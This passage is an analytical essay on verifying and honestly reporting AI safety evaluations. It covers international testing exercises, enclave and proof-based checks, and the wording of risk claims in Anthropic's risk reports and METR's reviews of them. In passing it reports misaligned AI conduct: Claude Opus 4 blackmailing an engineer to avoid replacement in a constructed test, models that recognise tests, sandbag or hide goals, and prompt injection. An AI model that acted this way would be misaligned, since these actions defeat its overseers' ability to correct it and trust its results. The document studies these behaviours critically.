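Government institutes have tested models together to work out how to do this across borders. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) started with a pilot led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. A second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

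*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which eight countries and the European Commission tested AI agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 158 tasks that the participants translated from English into eight other languages. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others were innocent requests that contained a trap, such as a request to post several tweets from a file in which one tweet included a password. Two models attempted the tasks, and both people and two other models graded their work.

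Singapore ran these tests, and the other participants helped to grade and analyse the results. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. This part of the exercise therefore tested agreement among graders much more than whether independent teams get the same score. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, which reports a follow-up exercise, concludes that human and automated grades can be inconsistent because opinions differ about a task and its context. Two honest teams could therefore report different safety rates from identical transcripts.

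The design may have hidden some of this disagreement. The human graders could consult the AI graders' verdicts, which may have pulled their own verdicts closer. The main measure also counted only disagreements over pass or fail. If a person thought an agent had carried out part of a fraud and the AI grader thought it had completed the fraud, both marked a fail, which counted as agreement.

The other part of the exercise covered hacking and came closer to a rerun by several teams. Three members of the network, including the EU's AI Office, ran the evaluations, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The published report includes separate analyses of prompt changes and of bugs in the virtual machines, the simulated computers on which agents work. Either could make two teams' scores differ for the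 same model.

The institutes wanted the exercise to improve their methods, and Seah and colleagues warn that test results and model capabilities were not the main focus, so a developer could not fairly cite it as confirmation that its model is safe. In the part on fraud and leaks, the report labels the models A to D and describes them only in general terms, such as "larger, closed-weights", so an outsider would struggle to repeat the tests on the same models.

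### A reproducibility rule for safety claims

Vishwarupe and colleagues, four computer scientists at Oxford, want the NeurIPS conference to require reproducible evidence for claims that a powerful model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. They argue that AI research holds these claims to a lower standard than less important ones. Researchers can often rerun an ordinary image-recognition result because the code and test set are public. But developers who report that outside testers found their model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons almost never publish the test protocol or the reason for their threshold.

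Vishwarupe and colleagues chose Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, as their main example because they considered the disclosure unusually cooperative. Anthropic published a technical report and an updated risk assessment, and UK AISI published its own evaluation of the model's hacking abilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues still found that Anthropic had redacted key sections of the risk report and relied heavily on internal methods to evaluate capabilities, and that outsiders could not reproduce the safety claims.

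Under their proposal, authors would list every safety claim in a paper, with its scope and the materials needed to check it. They would publish those materials if doing so was safe. Otherwise, a confidential panel of five to seven academics and government institute staff would examine them and publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. If nobody outside could examine a claim, even in confidence, authors could include it only as context, not to argue that a model was below a threshold or fit for release.

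The rule would cover only conference papers, but developers make most of these claims in system cards and risk reports. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies submit important work to NeurIPS because peer review gives it legitimacy. This may be true of research, but a company deciding whether to release a model can't wait months for reviewers. The panel would also start with at most five papers per conference. A regulator or a large customer could still adopt the principle without NeurIPS, by giving less weight to any claim whose evidence no outsider has examined.

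### Showing closed material to a second evaluator

Confidential review also works outside a conference. For example, an evaluator that writes 200 questions about dangerous biology could use a random 100 in its own test and reserve the rest for a trusted second evaluator. If a later model does much better on the used questions than on the reserved ones, the used ones have probably leaked into its training data. The public can read both evaluators' findings without ever seeing the questions.

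Every additional evaluator is also a security risk. Hurel and colleagues list risks including accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the test ends. They found that developers restrict access because of such worries, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Vishwarupe and colleagues want reviewers to stand aside if they have worked with the developer in the past five years. Because the field is small, this would exclude many of the people best able to judge the tests. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include secure access for independent evaluators among the research priorities agreed at an international meeting in Singapore.

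### Running the test in a sealed processor

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to run a test when the developer and the evaluator don't trust each other. The developer encrypts its model, the evaluator encrypts its questions and scoring code, and both send them into the enclave. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score, with a certificate signed by a secret key built into the hardware. The certificate ties the score to digital fingerprints of the exact model and test, and goes into a public log. (Computer scientists call such a certificate an attestation, but it comes from a machine and covers only what the machine ran.)

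When an evaluation runs in an enclave, the developer never sees the questions, so it can't train a model on them, and the evaluator never sees the model's weights. A customer who later uses the model in another enclave can get a certificate that a reply came from the model with the published score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table gives the costs and the accuracy on a general knowledge test.

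| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Similar processor without an enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure is for the processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

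The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so it ran a compressed version, which was less accurate. An enclave can certify that a compressed model came from the original, but this doesn't show that the two are equally capable. A developer that tested the compressed version and sold the original could have a genuine certificate for a score that understated the original's abilities.

Users also have to trust the maker of the enclave, in this case Amazon. Song objects that this only moves trust from the developer to the chip vendor's keys and software. Running the test on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which maker to trust, but then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the questions.

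### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026), researchers at Anthropic and several other institutions present a prototype called FlashProve. The developer publishes a commitment, a fingerprint of the model's weights that it can't later match to different weights. It can then produce a zero-knowledge proof for each reply, which shows a checker that the reply came from the committed model, without revealing the weights. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system that lacks this secrecy and would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

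Running FlashProve continuously takes a lot of GPU time. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), producing proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model with standard software, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers some 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds.

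The time and storage required are much more manageable for a single safety test than for a busy chatbot. At the reported speed of 110 tokens per second, one GPU could prove the answers to 500 short questions in about 78 minutes (500 × 1,024 / 110 ≈ 4,650 seconds). The proofs would fill about 9 GB, and an ordinary server could check them all in under two and a half hours.

An evaluator could also use proofs to check that a developer still serves the model it submitted for testing, without checking every reply. Suppose the developer secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of replies. If the evaluator picked 30 replies at random after receiving them and demanded a proof for each, the chance of catching at least one reply from the cheaper model would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%.

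But FlashProve is far from ready for the tests that matter most. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), while UK AISI's hacking test allowed up to 100 million. It also proves the output of a special version of the model that, unlike a normal commercial system, uses whole-number arithmetic and never picks tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number version's top choices, none matched at every position. If a developer tested the provable version and sold the ordinary one, customers would still have to trust that the two behave alike.

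Song's *FlashProve-Next*, a preprint by a single researcher, tries to close this gap by proving random samples of the ordinary computation. Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the words in every reply, and still pass. Song argues that realistic cheating, such as switching to a cheaper model for a whole reply, goes well beyond that limit. Lowering the limit to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

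A trusted evaluator who has the model's weights can use simpler methods. *TOPLOC*, for example, records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations, which a second party can verify with a fraction of the original computation. The public can't use this method to check a closed model because they don't have its weights.

### A proven score on a bad test

None of this technology improves the test itself. A proof or an enclave can confirm that the evaluator tested the stated model and, if the scoring code runs inside it, that nobody altered the score. But the evaluator may still have used weak prompts, too small a budget or questions unrelated to the danger. If a model deliberately gives wrong answers, the proof will still be valid. Song says the system is not meant to catch one version of this problem, in which a model strategically shortens its own reasoning.

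A developer could also run a test many times and publish only the result it likes. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a large pool of hacking tasks, and the developer runs 20 tests with 40 fresh tasks each. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40), or about 7.7 points, so the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be around 45%. The developer could publish that score with a valid proof, making the model look much less dangerous than it is. Readers can rule this out only if the developer announces the test and the number of runs in advance, or if a public log records every run as it starts.

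Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible, but they also want auditors to choose their own measures and make sure those measures capture the real risk. Both are necessary. For example, Anthropic's biology benchmark was saturated, so even a cryptographic proof of Claude Sonnet 3.7's score on it would not have ruled out danger.

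## Wording the conclusion and stating how much was checked

Before anyone can act on a test score, someone has to turn it into a sentence, such as "the risk is very low" or "the model remains below the threshold". Two honest writers with the same evidence can choose different sentences, and a regulator or board member who sees only the sentence may make a different decision depending on its wording.

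### What "very low" means to a reader

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own, against its intentions, in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic reached almost the same verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The phrase has no number attached, so one reader might take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance and another a 1 in 100,000 chance. For a catastrophe that would kill a million people, those readings imply 10,000 expected deaths and 10 expected deaths, respectively.

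Climate scientists have worked on this problem for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understand the words this way. They had 223 volunteers read 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the probability that each sentence conveyed. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also consult the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range next to each probability word.

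Even when the volunteers had the table, their estimates differed significantly from the official meanings. They tended to estimate towards the middle, reading "very unlikely" as more probable than the panel intended and "very likely" as less probable. Putting the range in the sentence brought their estimates closer to the official meanings.

Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, who read the sentences in 17 languages. Ranges inside the sentence again worked better than a separate table. They helped people distinguish the terms, and speakers of different languages agreed more about what the terms meant. The ranges reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. In an American study published in 2012, Budescu, Por and Broomell also found that people's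 politics and beliefs about climate change affected the numbers they chose, but the ranges helped regardless of those beliefs.

These experiments used sentences about the climate, so they can't show exactly how people read "very low" in a report on AI. But readers of the climate reports could at least look up the phrases in a table. If people read "very low" as they read "very unlikely", they will think the risk is higher than Anthropic meant. A reader who uses the climate panel's scale might take "very low" to mean anything up to 10%, which would be an enormous risk of catastrophe. People who distrust AI companies may also read the phrase differently from people who don't. "Not negligible" hardly helps, since it only rules out risks too small to matter, and people disagree about how small that is.

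The words also need to mean the same thing from one document to the next. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Most news coverage led with this change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. But METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already used both words for much the same risk. METR agreed that the risk was "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed conclusions. This did little harm at the time, but someone who later compared METR's summary with Anthropic's August 2026 rating would see "low" in both and might think that nothing had changed.

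Developers have a fair reason to avoid numbers. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency, so any figure would be a judgement and might look more precise than it is. They can address this by giving a wide range and explaining where it came from, as in "We think the chance that this model contributes substantially to a catastrophe within a year of release is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. This is the judgement of six members of staff, not a calculation." Numbers would also expose disagreements that words can hide, since a developer who thinks the risk is 1 in 500 and a reviewer who thinks it is 1 in 50,000 can both call it "very low".

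### Zero failures in 300 runs

Suppose an evaluator puts a model in situations that tempt it to deceive its user, runs the test 300 times and never sees it deceive anyone. It would be easy to write "the model does not deceive users", but the result supports a weaker statement. If the model deceives with probability p in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when

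p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true rate were above 1%, the evaluator would have had less than one chance in 20 of seeing no deception in 300 runs. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. Lower rates remain quite possible. A model that deceives once in 1,000 conversations would pass all 300 runs about 74% of the time. If it held a million conversations a day, it would deceive in about 1,000 of them. The evaluator would need about 30,000 clean runs to bring the upper bound down to 1 in 10,000.

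The bound can be much higher if the runs are not independent. If the evaluator ran each of 30 scenarios ten times, and the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there are only 30 independent observations and the upper bound is 9.5%. Missed failures also raise the bound. If the graders notice only half of all deceptions, 300 runs with no recorded deception are compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

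These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could produce 300 runs without deception even if it deceives elsewhere, and more runs of the same kind wouldn't reveal this. The evaluator could write: "We saw no deception in 300 runs across 30 scenarios. In similar scenarios, the true rate could still be about 1%, or nearly 10% if repeating a scenario adds no information. We don't know how often the model recognised the test."

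Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6 included a null result of this kind. Anthropic assessed the model's goals using simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals, monitoring of early use and outside testing, and stated that it had "found no evidence of dangerous coherent misaligned goals". METR agreed with this statement in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers the version of 11 February 2026. But the statement describes only what Anthropic found. Anthropic separately claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and METR marked its agreement with that claim as "Uncertain".

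The null result is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden its goals. A summary that mentioned METR's agreement with the null result but left out its uncertainty about hiding would therefore reassure readers more than METR intended. METR also objected that Anthropic never said, even roughly, how often or in what way the model would have to misbehave before Anthropic would suspect dangerous goals. Without that information, readers can't tell which results would have counted as bad news.

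Anyone reporting a null result should also state how much of the material the search covered. Anthropic used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic's staff did a basic check of those environments, which didn't seem more worrying than the rest, and this removed much of METR's concern. If neither search found a serious problem, an honest way to report the result would be "The scan found no serious problem in 96% of environments, and a brief human check found none in the others." Writing only "We found no serious problem" would hide the fact that some environments got only the brief check.

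### Just under a factor of two

Many safety policies require a developer to act once a measurement crosses a threshold, so the developer must describe an uncertain estimate as above or below it. Anthropic faced this choice in its August 2026 risk report. Its policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes this threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

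In the public version of the report, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic was less certain and said a factor above two was plausible. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, though the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

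METR published its review of this part of the report on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A reader told only that METR agreed the risk was low would not learn that the models might have crossed the threshold.

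Anthropic's public sentence can be defended as a statement of its best estimate, and Anthropic had a reason to lean towards "not yet" because it thought that estimate was probably a little high. But most people would take "not yet" to mean that Anthropic had established that the factor was below two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best estimate was 1.9, with a normally distributed uncertainty and a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance that the true factor exceeded two would be about 31%. With a best estimate of 1.97 and the same standard deviation, it would be about 44%. With only a few more words, Anthropic could have written, "Our best estimate is slightly below two, but we may already have passed it."

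In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish gave Anthropic's position that AI was speeding up its research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He did not mention the difference between the public and private wording. His argument for redacting METR's separate assessment is about what causes the acceleration. It gives little reason to withhold the company's doubt about whether it has passed a threshold, because a competitor can't copy a research method from the words "we may already have passed it".

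On 14 August, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. That was a fair account of the public text, because the doubt was already missing from the report before any journalist saw it.

Later evidence makes the August wording look worse but doesn't prove it wrong. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, concluded from METR's November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. But the assessment put the acceleration at a factor of around two in October, three months after the period the risk report covered. Its baseline was also Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, when AI was already giving researchers some help, whereas the policy's baseline is progress before AI assistance.

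A policy could prevent some of this trouble by specifying what happens when the answer is uncertain. It could require the developer to act when its best estimate crosses the threshold, or as soon as it can no longer rule out a crossing. The second rule is stricter and would cause more false alarms, and stronger safeguards take money and time. It still seems the better choice for an early warning, which is meant to give people time to prepare.

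### Levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how hard anyone looked for errors. Accountants have standard terms for this. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking claims such as a company's reported carbon emissions, an accountant can give one of two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. To give it, the accountant collects enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, and states the opinion that the claim is correct in all important respects.

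For limited assurance, the accountant does less work, often mainly questioning staff and looking for inconsistent figures. The accountant then words the conclusion negatively, stating that nothing has come to their attention to make them believe the claim is materially wrong. The value of that conclusion depends on how thoroughly the accountant checked, so the standard requires them to summarise the work and warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

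Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for a similar purpose in audits of AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular AI system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, including its internal systems and how it makes decisions. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out deception by the company on anything important.

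Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for developers of advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine its risks more broadly. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically and organisationally infeasible for now. If they are right, auditors cannot currently promise that a developer hasn't deceived them, and a law that requires only "an audit" doesn't specify how much confidence the result deserves.

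The levels would help a customer who can't judge an auditor's methods, but a single grade can hide uneven work. An auditor might test a model thoroughly but accept the company's account of its security. Brundage and colleagues want the grade to appear alongside the scope and reasoning of the audit, and each finding to state its assumptions and lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if more companies bought or invited audits.

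An evaluator can make clear how much it checked without using a formal scale. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say at the top that their review for METR is "relatively lightweight" and that they used only Anthropic's internal risk report. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Readers therefore know that METR examined Anthropic's argument but not the data behind it. "METR independently reviewed the section" would also be true, but many people would imagine a much deeper check.

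### The Nimrod sign-off

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British government appointed a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Much of it concerns the aircraft's safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use.

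The defence company BAE Systems prepared most of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had presented its work as finished without telling the ministry how much remained to be done. It had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ signed the work off without reading BAE Systems' reports or otherwise checking its work properly. Haddon-Cave also blamed the ministry's own team for managing the project poorly. He thought nearly everyone involved had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was safe after decades of flying.

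Anyone who saw the sign-off would reasonably have believed that an independent expert had examined the argument and found it sound. People may then have stopped looking for hazards because they thought somebody else already had, so a misleading sign-off can do more damage than no sign-off.

METR read the documents, asked many questions and published its objections, and nothing suggests that its reviews resemble QinetiQ's. But readers might use the results in a similar way. If a developer writes that "external experts reviewed our risk report", a board member can't tell whether the experts repeated the calculations, read the whole argument or skimmed a summary. The sign-off should state what the reviewers read, what they tested themselves and which hazards remained unresolved.

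### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the argument

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, from October 2025 and March 2026, show why one verdict isn't enough. Sabotage here means a model acting without human direction in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In both reviews, METR divided Anthropic's case into separate claims and graded each on whether Anthropic gave adequate information, whether its reasoning was rigorous and whether METR agreed. The table compares the grades.

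| | October 2025 (Claude Opus 4 and 4.1) | March 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's view of the main conclusion, that the risk is very low | Agree | Agree |
| Claims with important flaws in the reasoning | 3 of 16 | 8 of 15 |
| METR's name for that grade | "Non-critical" | "Significant issue(s)" |
| Claims with which METR did not fully agree | 2 of 16 | 6 of 15 |

The rows after the first suggest that Anthropic's case was considerably weaker in 2026 than in 2025, but someone who saw only the first row would think it was just as good. METR also renamed its middle grade, which complicates the comparison. In both reviews the grade meant roughly that METR had found a significant problem that did not overturn the main conclusion. The new name, "significant issue", seems better because it sounds like something to fix, whereas "non-critical" sounds like something a reader can ignore.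 But readers who noticed only the new name could overestimate how much had changed.

In 2025, METR's main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might pursue bad goals "instinctively", without writing out the reasoning that would reveal them. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and its experience with earlier models. In 2026, METR had two major objections. Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaved well because it recognised the tests, and it had given little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do alone, relying mainly on a small survey of its own employees.

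METR said it was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had this evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports the statement that the risk was very low, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for thinking so at the time.

METR accepted the conclusion of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, but only because of other evidence. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. "METR agrees with Anthropic" and "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate" are both accurate summaries of that review, but a reader who saw only one would be badly informed.

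Reviewers can also influence the argument before the public sees it. An earlier draft of METR's 2025 review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. The published review listed three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in response to the draft. These improvements also left readers with little idea of how well Anthropic reasons without METR's help. In 2026, METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions and recommended that readers use the review of the original.

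Some of the exchange still happened in private. Anthropic told METR that there were methodological problems in its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task. It said Claude Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. If METR had mentioned only the first change, readers would have missed the reason to be more careful with the rest of the report.

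The distinction between a conclusion and its argument matters most when a developer reuses the argument. Anthropic intended both sabotage reports to cover some future models. In 2026 METR mostly agreed, but it wanted Anthropic to add a condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. Weeks of uneventful public use had also reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic defends its next model with the same survey and tests, the new model will lack that evidence on the day of release. A board that remembers only that METR agreed would have no reason to ask what has replaced that evidence.

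## How qualifications are lost in summaries, slides and news reports

Most people who act on an evaluation never open the evaluator's report. They read a scorecard, a slide, a news story or a summary by a language model, all of which have to leave out most of the report. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines a small example from 2024. OpenAI had tested how well its GPT-4o model could change people's opinions. It rated the model's voice as low risk and found that its text only "marginally" crossed into medium risk, but the scorecard listed a single persuasion score, "Medium". Anyone who saw only the scorecard could not tell that the rating was marginal or that it came from text alone.

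OpenAI's label made the model look slightly more dangerous than the test did. Other omissions make a model look safer, so readers can't correct for omissions by always adjusting their estimate of the danger in the same direction.

### How results change in the retelling

Writers often leave out the conditions of a test. Samadi notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports how often prompt injection succeeded both with and without safeguards. (In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else.) If a sales brochure quoted only the rate with safeguards, a customer who built a product on the model without them would think the product was much safer than it was.

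A summary can make a lower bound sound like an upper bound. Samadi also describes a Google DeepMind report's warning that testing a defence against prompt injection only with ready-made attacks can create false confidence, because an attacker who studies the defence can adapt to it. Suppose ready-made attacks succeed 5% of the time. A determined attacker should expect to do at least that well, but the summary "attacks succeed 5% of the time" makes 5% sound like the most anyone could achieve.

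A statement that evaluators did not find something can become a claim that it does not exist. The Associated Press (AP) story about METR's November assessment of Anthropic, in the copy that ETV Bharat carried, said that researchers "found there were no 'bottlenecks'". But METR had left open the possibility that it had missed some.

Writers also cut a range to a single number, which matters most when someone uses that number in a calculation. METR estimated a doubling at Anthropic but warned that the factor might be nearer 1.3 or 3. The personal essay *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the factor of two to calculate how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve by more than a factor of two to double the total,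 and Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3. Testing new methods also takes computing power, so in her simple model the speed-up in researchers' labour is the square of that number.

Her figures fit a general formula. If overall progress speeds up by a factor a, and r is the old contribution of computing power divided by that of methods, then methods must improve a + (a − 1)r times as fast. Cotra's 2.5 to 3 implies that r is between 0.5 and 1. The labour speed-up is then

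- about 2.1 to 2.6 if a = 1.3,
- about 6 to 9 if a = 2,
- 16 to 25 if a = 3.

Cotra widened her own range to between 4 and 9, raised it to about 10 to allow for ideas getting harder to find, and called the result very uncertain. A reader who heard only "tenfold" would not know how much the answer could change given the uncertainty METR reported in the starting number.

Summaries and news reports also often leave out that the evaluator built an artificial situation. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer. Anthropic had invented a company and given the model emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair and would soon replace it with another AI system. The scenario was designed to leave the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Even when the emails said the replacement shared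 its values, the model chose blackmail in 84% of runs. This is a worrying result about behaviour under pressure, but a headline like "AI blackmails engineer" suggests a real victim, and the 84% figure doesn't measure how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

Finally, developers summarize outsiders' findings about them. In his reply to METR, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". METR had written nearly that, but it added that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" implying that such contributions could come soon. McCandlish left out that addition and METR's main estimate, the factor of two. Nothing he wrote was false, and he did report METR's view that progress could accelerate further.

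### What studies of other fields found

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg showed how repetition can turn a contested claim into an accepted one. The claim was that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, also injures the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease. Greenberg mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations between them that concerned this claim. Among the early laboratory studies, four supported the claim and six weakened it, but the four supporting studies received 94% of the citations to these ten. Many later papers repeated the claim without adding data, and some presented it as established while citing a paper that had only proposed it as a hypothesis. Greenberg found the same distortions in applications for government research grants.

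This was one claim in one small field, so it can't show how often this happens. But the same thing can easily happen in AI safety, because a claim looks better supported each time someone repeats it. In November 2026, ETV Bharat, NDTV and the American broadcaster KSL carried versions of the same AP story about METR's estimate. A board member who saw it on all three sites might think that three newsrooms had looked into it. Someone tracing a claim about an AI model may also find that the original page is redacted, whereas Greenberg could read the original studies.

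In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) asked where exaggeration in health news begins. They collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the scientific papers behind them and 668 news stories, and compared the strength of the claims in each. The table shows how often they found three kinds of exaggeration.

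| Exaggeration beyond the scientific paper | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the press release did | News stories that had it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results from animals applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study by Sumner and colleagues was observational, so it does not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Journalists might have exaggerated the same findings anyway. But the gaps are large, which suggests that much of the distortion is present before a journalist starts writing. The study also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage.

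A developer's launch post serves as a press release, so its wording probably shapes news coverage in a similar way. The direction of the distortion may differ, because a university usually gains from making a discovery sound bigger, while an AI company may want its model's abilities to sound impressive and its dangers small. A safety result can also lose its qualifications in the underlying report, before the announcement, because the developer often writes both. Outsiders often can't check the announcement of an AI evaluation against a published paper, as Sumner's team could with every press release.

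Many readers now get their summaries from language models. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models on abstracts and articles from leading science and medical journals and collected 4,900 summaries. They looked for claims broader than the original, such as a claim about "patients" when the scientists had described only the patients in their study, a past-tense finding restated in the present tense, or a result turned into a recommendation. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and a DeepSeek model overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Compared with summaries by human experts, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.7). Models asked to avoid inaccuracies tended to overgeneralise more.

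Changing the tense is especially misleading in safety results, because it turns a finding about some test runs into a claim about how the model behaves in general. Peters and Chin-Yee's results may not carry over fully to system cards, which are longer and less uniform than medical abstracts, and they counted a claim as overgeneralised even if it was true. The models they tested are also old now, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with the models of late 2026. Newer models did worse than older ones in their sample, though, so it would be unwise to assume that the problem has gone away. For now, a recipient who uses a model to summarise a safety report should check each conclusion against the original sentence, especially its tense and the tests it covers.

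### The slide about Columbia

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the damage with a computer model based on earlier impact tests, and they presented their results at NASA on 24 January.

One slide about the foam that hit the space shuttle Columbia was titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This meant, roughly, that the computer model had tended to predict deeper damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles than the tests produced. The reassuring title was based on tests with 3-cubic-inch pieces of foam, but the last line of the slide gave the size of the piece that hit Columbia as 1,920 cubic inches, which is 640 times as large. The test data were also for tiles, but the foam had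 hit a carbon panel on the front edge of the wing.

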